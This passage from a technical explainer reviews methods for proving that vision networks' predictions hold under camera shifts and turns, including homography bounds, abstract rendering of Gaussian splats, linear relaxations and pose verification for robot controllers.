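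The version that starts from a single view assumes that every unseen point stays behind a visible point that lands close to it in the picture. The formula works only if the two points land less than half a pixel apart. In the earlier example of a cup in front of a wall, moving the camera 2.5 mm sideways uncovers a strip of wall one pixel wide, which is too wide to meet this condition.

### Proofs without sampling

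A certificate based on votes can be false if the sample is misleading. *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations* (2023) argues that this is unacceptable where safety is critical, and instead bounds every pixel value and passes the bounds to a program that checks the network. The method is hard to scale. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the camera-movement task used networks of four and six layers, pictures of 32 × 56 pixels, and movement ranges such as 0.01 mm or 0.00025°. In the 2022 experiments, the largest shift and the left-right turns were 10,000 times as large.

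Durand and colleagues reach larger angles by restricting the scene. For flat surfaces and pure camera turns, a homography gives the exact position in the original photograph that each new pixel comes from. Their program samples a pixel's value at several angles and fits one straight line above the samples and another below. It then uses the value's greatest possible rate of change to check whether the lines still bound it between samples. For example, if a value can change by at most 1 per degree, and it is 0.3 and 0.4 at two angles 0.2° apart, it can't exceed 0.45 in between. Where the value could cross a line, the program moves that line outward.

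For a small network that classifies handwritten digits, this method verified 76% of cases for turns of up to 1°, 68% for 2°, 25% for 5° and none for 10°. For tiny photographs, it verified 7% of cases for a 5° turn, and computing the pixel bounds took an average of 31 minutes on a laptop. It verified no traffic signs under any of the six kinds of movement.

They also tested a classifier used to inform pilots whether the runway is visible. Only 16% of test pictures passed for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for camera turns of 1°, but the network had not been trained to be robust.

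A failed proof doesn't always mean that the network fails. The bounds also include pictures that no camera could take, and an error on one of those can block the proof. Black borders also contributed to some failures. For turns of up to 2.5°, filling those borders with a mirror image raised the verified share of tiny photographs from 34% to 42%.

### Bounding the renderer

Most scenes aren't flat, so a general proof needs bounds on a renderer that handles depth. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) developed such bounds in *Abstract Rendering* for Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as coloured blobs. Given a range of camera positions, their program works through each rendering step and computes the darkest and brightest value each pixel could take.

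Deciding which blob is in front is one of the hardest steps, because several blobs may each be the nearest when the camera's position is uncertain. A simple method treats all of them as fully visible, which can make the computed pixel white. Li and colleagues compare the blobs two at a time and dim each one according to the blobs that might cover it. In an example with three blobs, the simple method gave an upper bound of 0.653 on a pixel's red value, and theirs gave 0.575. The highest value in random samples was 0.574.

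The bounds are much looser for real scenes, which contain hundreds of thousands of blobs. The table gives the average gap between a pixel's lowest and highest colour, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. Random sampling can miss extreme values, so the true gap lies between the last two columns.

| Scene | Camera range | Time | Proven gap | Sampled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | Shift of up to 10 cm | 45 min | 0.85 | 0.31 |
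| Toy bulldozer | Turn of up to 17° | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Airport | Turn of up to 0.06° | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The pictures had at most 160 × 160 pixels. For the airport, the proven gap is 20 times the sampled one, so a network would have to tolerate much variation that the camera probably never produces. Splitting the range into smaller pieces tightens the bounds but takes longer. In a later paper with the same main title, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass such bounds through a neural network to certify its output.

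All these proofs concern the model of the scene. If the blobs reproduce a real garden badly, a valid proof about the blobs may not hold for the garden.

### Few parameters, many pixels

A single number, the angle, determines how a camera turn changes the whole picture, so an engineer only has to check the pictures produced by varying that angle. Covering 5° in steps of 0.01° takes 500 pictures, whereas trying just two values for each of 50,000 pixels would take 2 to the power of 50,000.

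A proof gets the full benefit only if it keeps track of how the pixels change together. The four-point example shows this for a lamp turning from 0° to 10°. The network's score rises from −0.039 to −0.013, so the answer is always "bowl". Suppose a verifier stores only each pixel's lowest and highest value. It must then allow for pixels 1 and 3 being at their brightest while pixels 2 and 4 are at their darkest:

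0.800 − 0.693 + 0.257 − 0.306 = +0.058

That score corresponds to "cup", so the proof fails, although no lamp angle produces this combination of pixel values. Storing separate limits for each pixel lets the pixels vary independently, as they would in a pixel attack. If the verifier instead bounds each pixel by straight lines that depend on the lamp's angle, it rules out most of the impossible combinations. The highest possible score is then about −0.009, which proves that the prediction is "bowl". Durand and colleagues use lines of this kind, and Li and colleagues use them inside the renderer.

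The advantage shrinks as more parameters vary. With 500 steps for each of the six numbers that describe a camera's pose, a grid would need about 16 million billion pictures. Smoothing doesn't need a grid, but simultaneous movements have to share one radius. With θ for a turn about a fixed axis and x, y and z for the shifts, Hu and colleagues require

√((θ/σ_θ)² + (x/σ_x)² + (y/σ_y)² + (z/σ_z)²) < ½ × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

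If the four movements share this allowance equally, each can go only half as far as it could alone. The formula also seems to need equally strong random shifts in all directions, because turning the camera changes the directions in which it then shifts. The experiments changed only one number at a time, which avoided this problem, but bumping a tripod usually changes all six.

*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) does cover all six, for estimating where the camera is. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) makes the same task easier to verify by using a known flat target and a network whose weights come from the camera's geometry instead of training.

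A robot's owner also needs to know how a changed picture affects the robot's movements. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, bound the set of pictures a system could see in each state and use it to bound the states the system could reach next. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies verification to the actions of robot policies. For a robot arm, a limit on the size of the error may be more useful than a proof that the output never changes, because a gripper that lands 2 mm off target can often still pick up a cup.
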